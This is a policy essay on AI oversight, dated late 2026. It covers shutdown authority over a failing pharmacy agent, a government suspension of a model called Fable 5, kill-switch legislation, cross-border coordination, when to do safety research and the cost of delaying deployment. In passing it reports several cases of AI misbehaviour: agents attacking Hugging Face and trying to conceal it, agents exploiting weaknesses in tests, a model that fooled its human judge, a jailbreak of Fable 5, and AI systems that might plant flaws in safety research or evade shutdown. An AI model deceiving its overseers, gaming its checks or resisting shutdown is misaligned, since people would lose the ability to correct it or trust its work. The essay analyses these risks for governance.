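Suppose a company in San Francisco sells an AI agent that orders medicines for pharmacies. The agent runs on a cloud provider's servers in Ireland, and 3,000 pharmacies in Kenya use it. The company has also published the model's weights, and an unknown number of people run their own copies. At 9 a.m. in Kenya, when it is 11 p.m. the previous day in San Francisco, Kenya's main wholesaler changes the format of its order numbers. The agent mistakes the pharmacies' standing insulin orders for duplicates and starts cancelling them.

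| Who | What they can switch off | Roughly how fast | On whose order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, in California | Every copy it hosts, for all customers | Minutes once somebody decides, but hours if staff are asleep or want legal advice | Its own, or the US government's |
| The cloud provider, in Ireland | The developer's servers, perhaps including some that run other products | Minutes, once somebody tells it what is wrong | Its own, if its contract allows, or an Irish court's |
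| A pharmacy in Kenya | Its own agent's access to the wholesaler | Seconds, if someone has noticed and knows how | Its own, or the Kenyan government's |
| Someone running a downloaded copy | That copy | Nobody knows, because there is no list of people to call | Their own, or their government's if it can find them |
| The wholesaler | All automatic cancellations, whichever copy sends them | Minutes | Its own |

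The developer can stop the most copies at once, but the first complaints will probably go to the wholesaler. Kenya's government can tell pharmacies to disconnect the agent, but it has to reach 3,000 of them and has no direct power over a company in California. The European Union can act against a model in its market, but that wouldn't necessarily help anyone in Kenya.

The wholesaler had no part in building or running the AI, but it may be in the best position to act. If it refuses automatic cancellations for a day, it also stops the downloaded copies, which the developer can't recall. This works because all the harm passes through one company, so it would not work against agents breaking into thousands of unrelated servers.

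Nikki Bhargava, a lawyer interviewed in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, says some businesses are already asking AI suppliers for a way to stop a system. They can't just turn off software that runs on somebody else's computers, and most don't have the technical means to build a switch into it. A pharmacy could ask for a switch in its contract, and should also find out how to cancel the agent's password.

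### An order that took under five hours

In June 2026 one government's order led to two models being shut off everywhere, though no system had run out of control. On 12 June, Anthropic was ordered to keep all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. An American official told Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the order. Anthropic cut off everyone because, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

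Willison (2026), a software blogger, had a script send Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute that evening. The model stopped answering at 9:59pm, 4 hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived. Knight Capital's faulty trading software did all its damage in about a sixth of that time. Anthropic might have moved faster in what it recognised as an emergency, but it only had to follow a single order from its own government and didn't have to track down any copies.

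The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later found that every other model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including China's Kimi K2.7, which an American order to an American company can't withdraw. If that is right, the order took a product away from hundreds of millions of people without removing the ability that worried the government.

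In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest, but its request is reasonable because a developer can't fix a fault that nobody has described to it.

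Anthropic added a filter for the reported technique, the government lifted the controls on 30 June, and most users regained access to Fable 5 the next day. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, the episode was the first time a government's intervention had suspended general access to a model, and other countries now have a strong incentive to develop their own models or find less restrictive suppliers. If they do, a future US order will stop a smaller share of the world's AI.

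### What the laws require, and when

The laws on the most capable models mostly require developers to describe their precautions before deployment and report failures afterwards.

| Law | Before deployment | Only after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice, enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Assess and reduce serious risks; companies that sign the code send regulators a safety report before a model goes on the market | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity; regulators can request a restriction, withdrawal or recall |
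| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, and a report on each new model by the time it comes out | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework | Report within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Duties similar to those in the other two states, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Similar duties again; the next audit can also examine what went wrong |

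New York's rules apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of large developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits are annual, so auditors could examine a company between releases, as METR recommends. Britain had no AI-specific law at the start of 2026, according to the House of Lords Library.

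Europe's code of practice is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who follow it must tell regulators within two days, the shortest deadline, if a model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, and within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, according to the law firm BCLP. They then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the problem, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. The reports must explain the root cause, which other developers would badly need to know.

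These deadlines are far too long for stopping a fast failure. They are meant to help governments learn from failures, and for that a careful report after two weeks may be worth more than a hasty one after two days. A government that also wants to help contain a failure needs a phone call from the company within the first hour, even if the company doesn't yet know what has happened.

The EU has the clearest power to take a model off the market. The European Commission can request a recall under *Article 93*, and its AI Office can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. But the Commission says it prefers to start with talks and use its formal powers for cases that the talks don't resolve. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the office may also hold a structured dialogue before it requests measures, and that a company's promises there can become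 legally binding. This process is sensible for a developer whose testing is poor, but it would not work for the insulin orders.

None of the four laws requires developers to prove before release that they can stop a model within a given time, though an American bill comes closer to doing so.

### The American kill switch bill

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to give the Department of Homeland Security power over AI shutdowns. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would apply to companies that offer others a system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, if they earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to cut off individual users, stop the model from running and shut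 it down altogether.

In an emergency, the procedure would be:

1. The department decides that a serious incident has occurred, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.
2. It orders a proportionate response, which could be anything from suspending one account to a full shutdown.
3. The company carries out the order as soon as practicable, keeps the model's weights and records, and warns users where it can. The department then checks that the company has complied.
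4. The company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the department doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court.

Ignoring an order could cost $20 million a day, and other violations $2 million a day. When writing the rules, the department would have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model down or moving its users to an earlier version. It would also have to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

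The insulin failure might not qualify as an incident at first. An unintended action counts if it kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage. A system that pursues a goal its developer didn't intend also counts, but the company's lawyers could argue that the agent was pursuing its intended goal of removing duplicates and doing it badly. The government might then have to wait until ten people had died. A better rule would let it act on a credible risk of that much harm, perhaps with a shorter time limit on the order.

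The attack that prompted the bill might not qualify either. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill exempts incidents during structured testing and applies to systems offered to third parties, while OpenAI's breach began in a test with an unreleased model. Lawyers could dispute whether agents inside another company's servers are still in a test, but it would be harder to argue that OpenAI was offering the main model to third parties.

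CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* compares the Act to an encryption chip that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in government access. A year later, researchers found a flaw that let unauthorised people exploit that access. The article argues that a compulsory off switch would likewise give attackers a way to disable banks, power grids and water systems that depend on AI. It also warns that foreign governments won't want to rely on agents that an American company can turn off remotely.

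The comparison with the chip is weak when a model runs on its developer's own servers. Anthropic cut off Fable 5 without any new switch, because a company that provides a service can always stop providing it. An attacker who took over the company's controls could do the same today. The bill would mainly authorize a government to use those controls and require that they be kept working. But the worry about dependence is sound, and it gives operators of essential systems another reason to keep a substitute ready.

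In Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), a group of lawyers and technologists prefer rigorous testing, secure design and resilience to a kill switch. Those are all worth having, but a company still needs to know what to do when they fail. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) raises the opposite worry, that the switch would be too weak, since it still relies on the company's cooperation and a more sophisticated model might find a way around it. Regular drills would provide some evidence about whether the company would cooperate. To prevent a workaround, the switch has to be somewhere the model can't reach.

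Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports the bill, calling it a "commonsense safeguard". In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If it doesn't, someone will have to reintroduce the bill, but by then Lieu will hold the fourth-highest Democratic post in a House that his party controls.

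### Plans for an emergency that crosses borders

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The call contains no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

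The alerts could still be useful. If the developer of the pharmacy agent had signed, it would at least have promised to warn others, though the company would largely decide how quickly to do so and whether to include Kenya. Two weeks after the Paris Call, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). That would bring in many countries that use AI systems but don't build them. However, a year is very little time to agree on a treaty if the countries that build these systems are reluctant.

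RAND's report for the British government recommends a shared definition of loss of control, because two governments can't coordinate a response if only one of them thinks there is an emergency. The House of Lords Library's summary adds that governments should consider compulsory incident reports and protect employees who disclose problems. It also describes a proposal by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, that countries set up matching off switches for AI systems that have escaped human control. The centre also proposes making cloud providers liable for escaped systems running on their hardware, which would give the provider in Ireland a reason to look for them.

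*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, borrows a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. It lists seven warning signs, including deception, efforts to avoid shutdown and unauthorised acquisition of resources. The warning levels run from 0, for normal operation, to 5, when control has fundamentally broken down and corrections no longer work.

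A shared scale would save time in a crisis, but this one needs sharper boundaries. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use. The description of Level 4 mentions widespread incidents, three or more signs in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. The institute put the July attacks at Level 2, but the one on Hugging Face involved attempted concealment and measurable harm, so someone could argue for Level 4. Governments would need to agree in advance on how to classify such attacks and what each government must do when the level rises.

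### What aviation has

Aviation regulators deal with a similar problem, since airlines in dozens of countries may fly the same aircraft design. Under the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, a country that registers its first aircraft of a type tells the country responsible for the design. The design country then knows whom to warn, and it must pass on any safety instructions it makes compulsory. Information about faults goes back to the manufacturer. Each government can also ground the aircraft on its own register.

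The Boeing 737 MAX shows how international aviation regulation can work and how it can fail. Nine days after the first crash, in Indonesia in October 2018, American regulators issued an emergency instruction on how pilots should handle the fault. The warning spread worldwide, but the remedy was inadequate, and a second aircraft crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019. China grounded the type the next day and the European Union the day after. The United States, which had certified the design, did not ground it until 13 March.

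AI has no equivalent of the aircraft register. The Californian developer knows its paying customers, but Kenya's government may not know that 3,000 pharmacies depend on the same agent, and nobody knows who has the downloaded copies. No treaty makes any government responsible for the model or requires California to share incident reports with Kenya. Countries could fix much of this by agreement, starting with a list of contacts available at any hour and a register of AI systems in essential services. They would still have a harder job than aviation regulators, because a model shut down in one country can be copied and run in another, which is impossible with a grounded aircraft.

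### One order or many

Whether divided authority makes failures harder to stop depends on how many governments have to act. Suppose copies of a model are running in ten countries, and each government has to stop the copies in its own. If each has a 90% chance of acting within a day, independently of the others, the chance that all ten do is only 35%. Publishing a model's weights creates this situation, which is a strong argument for settling the question of control first.

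A single order may be enough to stop a model that one company hosts. If any of the ten governments could get the company to stop the model for everyone, and each had only a 20% chance of acting, the chance that at least one would act would be 89%. Divided authority is then a safeguard, as it was when China grounded the 737 MAX before the United States did. It also means more mistaken shutdowns. If each government had a 5% chance a year of ordering one needlessly, the chance of at least one a year would be 40%. In practice, few governments have that much power over a foreign developer, and most could only block the model at home.

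Americans are having a version of this argument about state AI laws. Supporters of a federal moratorium on these laws say differing state rules would be hard to follow and would slow American companies competing with China. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) calls this a handy argument for companies that want to avoid regulation. An article in Lawfare says opponents of the state laws should be able to describe a better federal law and give some reason to expect Congress to pass it.

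Congress hasn't settled whether states can go beyond federal AI rules. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on oversight of the most capable AI, would stop states from adding new duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast reports that one of the bill's sponsors proposed in November to make the federal rules a minimum instead and keep stricter state laws, but had not yet published revised text. Lieu also wants a federal minimum.

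Differences between state rules offer a chance to learn. By 2028 officials could compare the incident reports that New York gets within 72 hours with those that California gets within 15 days, and see whether Illinois's auditors find problems that companies had missed. The comparison will be imperfect, because a company that sells one model everywhere will probably follow the strictest rule everywhere. If Illinois's audits make a model safer, it will be safer in California too, which will make California's laxer rule look more effective than it is.

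This kind of experiment suits rules about reports and audits, where a poor choice leads to some extra paperwork or a late warning and a legislature can amend the rule the next year. It is a poor way to decide whether developers may publish a dangerous model's weights, because by the time a country regretted allowing it, copies would already be in other countries.

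## How early should safety research be done?

People may regret publishing a model's weights when it is too late to undo, and the same can happen with other decisions about technology. David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University, described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they can't foresee its harms well enough to know what to change. By the time it is widely used and they can see the harms, changing it is slow and expensive. For example, a city could have planned its suburbs around trams in 1920 at little extra cost, but few planners foresaw how much time people would later spend in traffic. By 1970 the traffic was obvious, but many people already lived where they couldn't shop without a car.

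Collingridge had little faith in better forecasts and advised people to favour decisions they could easily correct. That advice suits iterative deployment, but it concerns what people build and adopt, and research commits them to far less. If a company studies how to stop an agent ten years before it sells one, and the study proves useless, it has lost little more than its researchers' time. Holding back a finished agent for two years achieves very little if nobody works on safety in the meantime. When to do the research is therefore a separate question from when to release the system, and someone who favours early release can still want safety research to start years earlier.

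### Overpopulation on Mars

Some AI researchers have argued that early safety research is a waste of effort. In a 2015 interview that appears in Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu, said that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He guessed that evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, so far off that he didn't know how to work on it productively. Fortune (2016) reported that a year later he told a conference he had no objection to committees studying the question but didn't want to be on one.

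Ng was claiming both that the danger was distant and that nobody could do useful work on it yet. The second claim could be true even if the danger were close. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a version of the second claim in 2024 by comparing AI to aircraft. He argued that nobody could have made long-distance passenger jets safe in 1925, because nobody had invented the turbojet. Engineers later made jets very safe by refining real designs over decades. LeCun expects AI safety to come about the same way, as part of building the systems.

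Stuart Russell replies, mostly in *Human Compatible*, that the right time to start depends on how long a solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in fifty years, nobody would suggest waiting until year forty-five to start work. He also thinks Ng chose the wrong comparison, because nobody is trying to overpopulate Mars, while AI companies are spending enormous sums to build machines more intelligent than people. He compares this to humanity already planning a move to Mars without having considered what anyone will breathe.

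Russell agrees with LeCun that safety belongs in the design. He has pointed out that civil engineers don't treat building bridges that stay up as a separate speciality. But he thinks the usual design, which gives AI a fixed objective, is itself the fault, so refining it won't make AI safe. LeCun's comparison with jets, like Agar's with car batteries, also assumes that people can survive the failures they learn from.

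Later events gave each side some support. In 2019 Russell, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio debated whether AI could ever come to understand human values, according to Transformer. Developers then mostly trained their most impressive systems by trial and error in simulated worlds, where a system might play millions of games against itself and learn nothing about people. Soon afterwards they turned to training on human writing, and language models picked up much of that understanding from the text. Someone who had spent the 2010s devising a way to teach values to a game-playing program might reasonably feel that Ng had a point. (A model that understands what people value may still not act on it.)

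However, in 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI on human approval, partly as safety research. Five years later, OpenAI used it to turn a language model into ChatGPT. The early research was therefore very useful for a kind of system the researchers had not been working on. The method's main weakness was also visible from the start, because the simulated hand that learned to fool its judge was trained this way. But the method also made chatbots easier to sell, which probably brought forward the deployment that safety researchers worry about.

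In September 2026 Ng called warnings of extinction science fiction and a public relations wave meant to shape regulation, the same view he gave a US Senate forum in 2023 (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*). Companies' motives are not evidence about how dangerous AI is, though some companies may well hope to shape regulation, and Russell, who also gives such warnings, is a professor. LeCun now argues for a different kind of AI, which would plan its actions towards a goal within guardrails that engineers build in. That brings him closer to Russell's view that the basic design matters, though the two would build different machines. Russell said in December 2025 that safe AI is possible but that companies won't produce it without regulation, Transformer reports.

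Governments have started preparing while researchers still disagree. Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's security service MI5, said in October 2025 that it would be reckless to ignore AI's potential to cause harm, though he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios". He wanted MI5 and others to think now about what defence might require in later years, according to the House of Lords Library.

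### When an hour of work does the most good

In 2014, the philosopher Toby Ord asked when an hour of work on existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or its whole future, is worth most. He found in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* that the answer depends on the kind of work.

His reason for waiting is nearsightedness, meaning that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what shape it will take. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may find out that it was the wrong kind, that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway, or that new rules would have helped more than new techniques. In any of these cases, they could have achieved more by starting later with better information. The work on game-playing programs is a fair example.

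Other kinds of work are worth more if people do them early. One is what Ord calls course setting, because a field heading in the wrong direction wastes less effort the sooner someone notices. Training is useful for longer if it comes at the start of a career. An hour of persuading others to join the field could produce a hundred hours of work later, because some recruits will recruit more people. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific technical research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while work on direction or growth had ten times as much. He gave these figures to illustrate how large the effects could be, and did not measure them.

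Ord's conclusions also relied on a forecast. In a survey of 174 experts, the median date by which AI would have a 50% chance of roughly matching humans was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers, so he planned on having 25 to 35 years. A field that grows by 20% a year will be about 95 times as large after 25 years, but only 1.7 times as large after three. Someone who expects dangerous AI in three years therefore has a much stronger reason than Ord did to do the technical work instead of recruiting students.

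Ord accepted that some technical work could be worth doing even with decades to spare, because it can show whether a risk is credible and make the subject respectable enough for other academics to join. Researchers have since found a way to reduce the nearsightedness of early work. They deliberately produce misaligned behaviour in real models and test remedies on it, much as biologists study fruit flies. This gives them an early look at a later problem, provided the behaviour they produce resembles what a future system would do.

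### Ten steps in a row

Ord's last reason for starting early is that some work has to happen in sequence, just as builders can't put up the fifth floor of a skyscraper before the fourth. He was least sure of this effect, because examples from business suggested a lead time of only a couple of years, and he saw no clear way to weigh it against the danger of working on the wrong problem.

Suppose learning how to keep an agent honest during very long projects takes ten experiments, each designed from the results of the one before. Each experiment takes six months, of which researchers spend two thinking, writing code and analysing results, and four waiting while a model trains and the agents do their work.

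| How they do the work | One step | All ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| One team | 6 months | 5 years |
| Ten teams | 6 months | 5 years |
| One team, with AI making its own two months of work ten times as fast | 4.2 months | 3.5 years |
| One team, with every part ten times as fast | 0.6 months | 6 months |

Adding nine more teams saves no time, because no team can start the second experiment until the first is finished. If developers will need the answer in three years, a team that starts today will have finished six experiments by then, whatever its budget.

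Extra teams help when experiments fail. If each attempt at a step has only a 50% chance of working, one team needs two attempts per step on average, so the project takes about ten years. If eight teams try different approaches at once, at least one will almost always succeed, which brings the time back to about five years, the minimum for any number of teams.

A project like this is therefore a good candidate for an early start if researchers are fairly confident they will need the answer. If each step has only a small chance of still mattering by the end, the difficulty of predicting which work will be useful may outweigh the benefit of starting early.

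### Leaving the research to AI

AI companies hope to avoid much of this problem by having AI do the safety research shortly before they need it. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) calls this the companies' main alignment strategy, and the bumpers approach depends on it for the most capable systems. The strategy is attractive because researchers working that late could examine something close to the system they need to control, and because AI would do the work faster than people could.

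There is some evidence that automated safety research can work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known faults to reduce, including deception and sycophancy. Each agent worked on one fault at a time. It searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, checked the scores on public safety tests and tried again. For all ten faults, the best methods brought significant improvements while largely preserving the models' other abilities. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents' best methods did better than those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours to devise methods for the same tests. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas as a starting point didn't help.

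The contest was somewhat uneven, because eight hours is not long for a person to do research. The more important limit is that people had already found these ten faults and built tests for them. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2026) expects AI to become good at running safety experiments with little special effort, because the same skills help make AI more capable. He thinks conceptual work, such as deciding what to aim for and how to measure it, is much harder to automate. An agent can quickly find out which training makes a model admit more of its mistakes in a test. It is harder to settle whether those admissions are a good measure of honesty, and no score shows when someone has got it right.

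That suggests people can leave many experiments until AI can do them cheaply, and in the meantime work on the questions whose answers AI will need. frmsaul suggests something similar, giving the example of whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

One objection to having each generation of AI align the next is that the first generation must already be trustworthy. The same objection applies to using AI for safety research, because a misaligned system could plant flaws in the research meant to detect systems like itself. METR's investigators faced a small version of this problem when they read the records of the Hugging Face attack with help from an agent that had taken part in it.

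How serious the objection is depends on whether people can recognise bad work. Suppose that AI researchers produce 1,000 results a month, that ten contain a deliberate flaw, and that people have time to check 50 at random. They have about a 40% chance of examining at least one flawed result in any month, and a more than 99% chance over a year. That would be quite a good safeguard if they could spot the flaw, but otherwise even checking all 1,000 would make them no safer. Chen and colleagues chose faults with public tests partly for this reason, since a test score doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of the agent's reasoning. An agent could still exploit a weakness in the test, as OpenAI's agents tried to do.

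Developers can therefore safely give a fairly untrustworthy AI the tasks whose results they can check. For other tasks, they need either a trustworthy AI or a better way to supervise AI. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, told Transformer that basic methods for supervising smarter systems had worked better than he expected, but that people had put less effort into developing them than he had hoped. He said that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far beyond human ability.

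### Progress at twice the speed

How long people have to prepare depends on how fast AI improves, and in November 2026 METR published evidence that it is improving faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing about 15 employees. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate because, as METR discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

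The figure is uncertain even without the redactions. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how analysts treat the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. Nobody knows how well it applies to messier work without clear answers. Still, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published that April, had also found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI ability across the field.

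METR's tentative guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, who works at METR but not on this assessment, estimates how much faster the company's researchers would have to be working:

1. A model's abilities depend on how much computing goes into training it and on how good the training methods are. If computing grows at its old rate, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
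2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computers to run experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress is proportional to √(labour × computing). To go two to three times as fast on the same computers, labour must rise by the square of that, or four to nine times.
3. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, so they need still more labour to keep up the pace. She settles on a speed-up of about ten times.

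She compares this to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside, which is different from having ten times as many researchers. If she is right, AI can speed up work that has to happen in sequence, which hiring more researchers could not do. But it can't shorten the waiting, which took up most of each step in the example above.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks AI's share of the acceleration is below 50%. A company whose researchers have more ideas has a strong incentive to buy more computers to test them, and those computers account for part of the acceleration. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing used to train models, but that finding doesn't cover computers used for experiments. If the acceleration comes mostly from AI doing the work, safety researchers with the same AI may speed up too, but if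 it comes largely from extra computers, they will speed up only if the company gives them some.

Faster progress makes Ng's position harder to defend. He thought the danger was too distant for anyone to work on productively, but researchers now have capable systems to study and some real failures to explain. Faster progress is also a problem for LeCun's position, because refining a design takes time. If users take six months to reveal a fault, engineers can fix it before the next generation of models when generations arrive yearly, but not when they arrive every six months.

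If the danger is near, Russell's argument for starting before it arrives becomes stronger, but his remedy becomes harder to carry out. A new foundation for AI that takes ten years to develop won't help with systems that arrive in three, unless someone delays them. On Ord's analysis, researchers can better foresee which work will be useful when the threat is closer, so technical work becomes more valuable and recruitment less so. But nobody can be sure how close the threat is. Ord's later essay *Broad Timelines* argues that people should accept deep uncertainty about when AI will transform the world and plan a portfolio of work to suit. That seems wise, since METR's own range includes almost no acceleration.

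Faster AI development could help or hurt the plan to use AI researchers for safety work. Suppose that at the old pace a developer would have had 12 months between the first model able to do most safety research and the first model too dangerous to rely on. At twice the pace, it has six. If AI makes safety research three times as fast, the developer can do as much in those six months as it would previously have done in 18, so it is better off. If safety research speeds up by only a fifth, because people still have to do the conceptual part, the developer can do only about seven months' worth, almost half less than it could have done in the original 12.

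Some people think there is hardly any time left. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concludes that "we are running out of time". (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The extrapolation Cotra describes assumes that the speed-up keeps producing further speed-ups. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR reported that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it might soon.

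Warnings can also arrive late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, basing this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress.

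A company that goes faster could at least put some of the extra capacity into safety, but the public has no good way of knowing whether Anthropic does. METR had planned to check how the company divides its computing between making models more capable and making them safer. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion.

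## What does waiting cost, and can one developer wait alone?

A developer can give safety researchers more time by holding back a finished system. But in the meantime people go without whatever the system would have done for them, and a competitor may release something worse.

### When a delay pays

Waiting pays if:

fall in the chance of catastrophe × loss in a catastrophe > benefits forgone

The gains and losses from waiting are easiest to compare in years of AI's benefits. Suppose a two-year delay gives up two years of benefits but cuts the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 3%. If a catastrophe would make people lose 500 years of benefits, the delay saves an expected ten years, or 2% of 500. If people could recover and would lose only 50 years, it saves one. The delay breaks even if a catastrophe would make them lose 100 years.

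If nobody uses the two years to make the system safer, the risk stays at 5% and the delay is a pure loss of two years.

A less careful rival can cancel the benefit of waiting. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a rival deploys during the delay, and that its deployment would carry an 8% risk of catastrophe. The risk of waiting is then 40% of 8% plus 60% of 3%, which comes to 5%, so the delay doesn't reduce the risk. If the rival is certain to deploy, waiting raises the risk to 8%.

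That sum assumes that deploying first would let the careful developer keep the rival's system from doing harm. If the rival will deploy regardless, and either system could independently cause a catastrophe, the total risk is 12.6% if the careful developer hurries and 10.8% if it waits. A less careful rival is therefore a reason to hurry only if deploying first would stop the rival or protect people from its system.

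### Living long enough to benefit

Bostrom's 2026 paper on timing makes the best-known argument that waiting does great harm. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with heart disease who must decide whether to have a risky operation now or wait for a more skilful surgeon. About 170,000 people die every day, and he assumes that superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing ageing. People now alive have about 40 years left on average, but would have about 1,400 if they kept the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds. On those figures, launching superintelligence would raise their life expectancy compared with never building it, even if it had a 96% chance of killing everybody.

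The choice is less stark when people can wait for the risk to fall. Someone who can expect to live another 40 years has about a 5% chance of dying during a two-year delay, before the cure arrives. In the example above, that delay would lower the person's chance of dying in a catastrophe by only two percentage points, so under Bostrom's model, launching at once would be better.

In the simplest version of the model, safety work reduces the risk by the same fraction, *g*, every year. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to:

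(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here *m₀* is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (2.5%), *m₁* is the rate afterwards (0.07%), and *r* is −ln(1 − g). The formula gives these waiting times:

| Risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
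| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and safety improves at a moderate pace. A short wait is enough if safety improves very fast, and if it improves very slowly, people die during the wait while the risk barely falls.

Bostrom favours a brief pause once a system exists, because researchers can then study it and use it to help them. He expects some weeks or months of very rapid safety progress, then about a year of fairly rapid progress, then slower progress, so a pause of a few months or a few years would capture most of the gain.

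These results depend heavily on whose interests count. Bostrom leaves out future generations and says a full judgement would have to consider other important factors. Extinction would deprive people not yet born of everything, while a ten-year delay would deprive them of little, so anyone who gives them much weight should be willing to wait far longer. Among people alive now, a healthy 20-year-old has time to wait for a safer launch, but an 85-year-old probably doesn't. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

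### What growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept to get richer. He imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance of ending humanity in each year of use.

How long people should use the AI depends on how quickly extra income loses value as they get richer. If every doubling of income is worth the same, they should use it for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three risk of extinction. If extra income loses value faster, at a rate economists often assume, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and would have run a 4% risk. If the yearly risk of extinction is 2% instead of 1%, they should not use the AI at all under either assumption.

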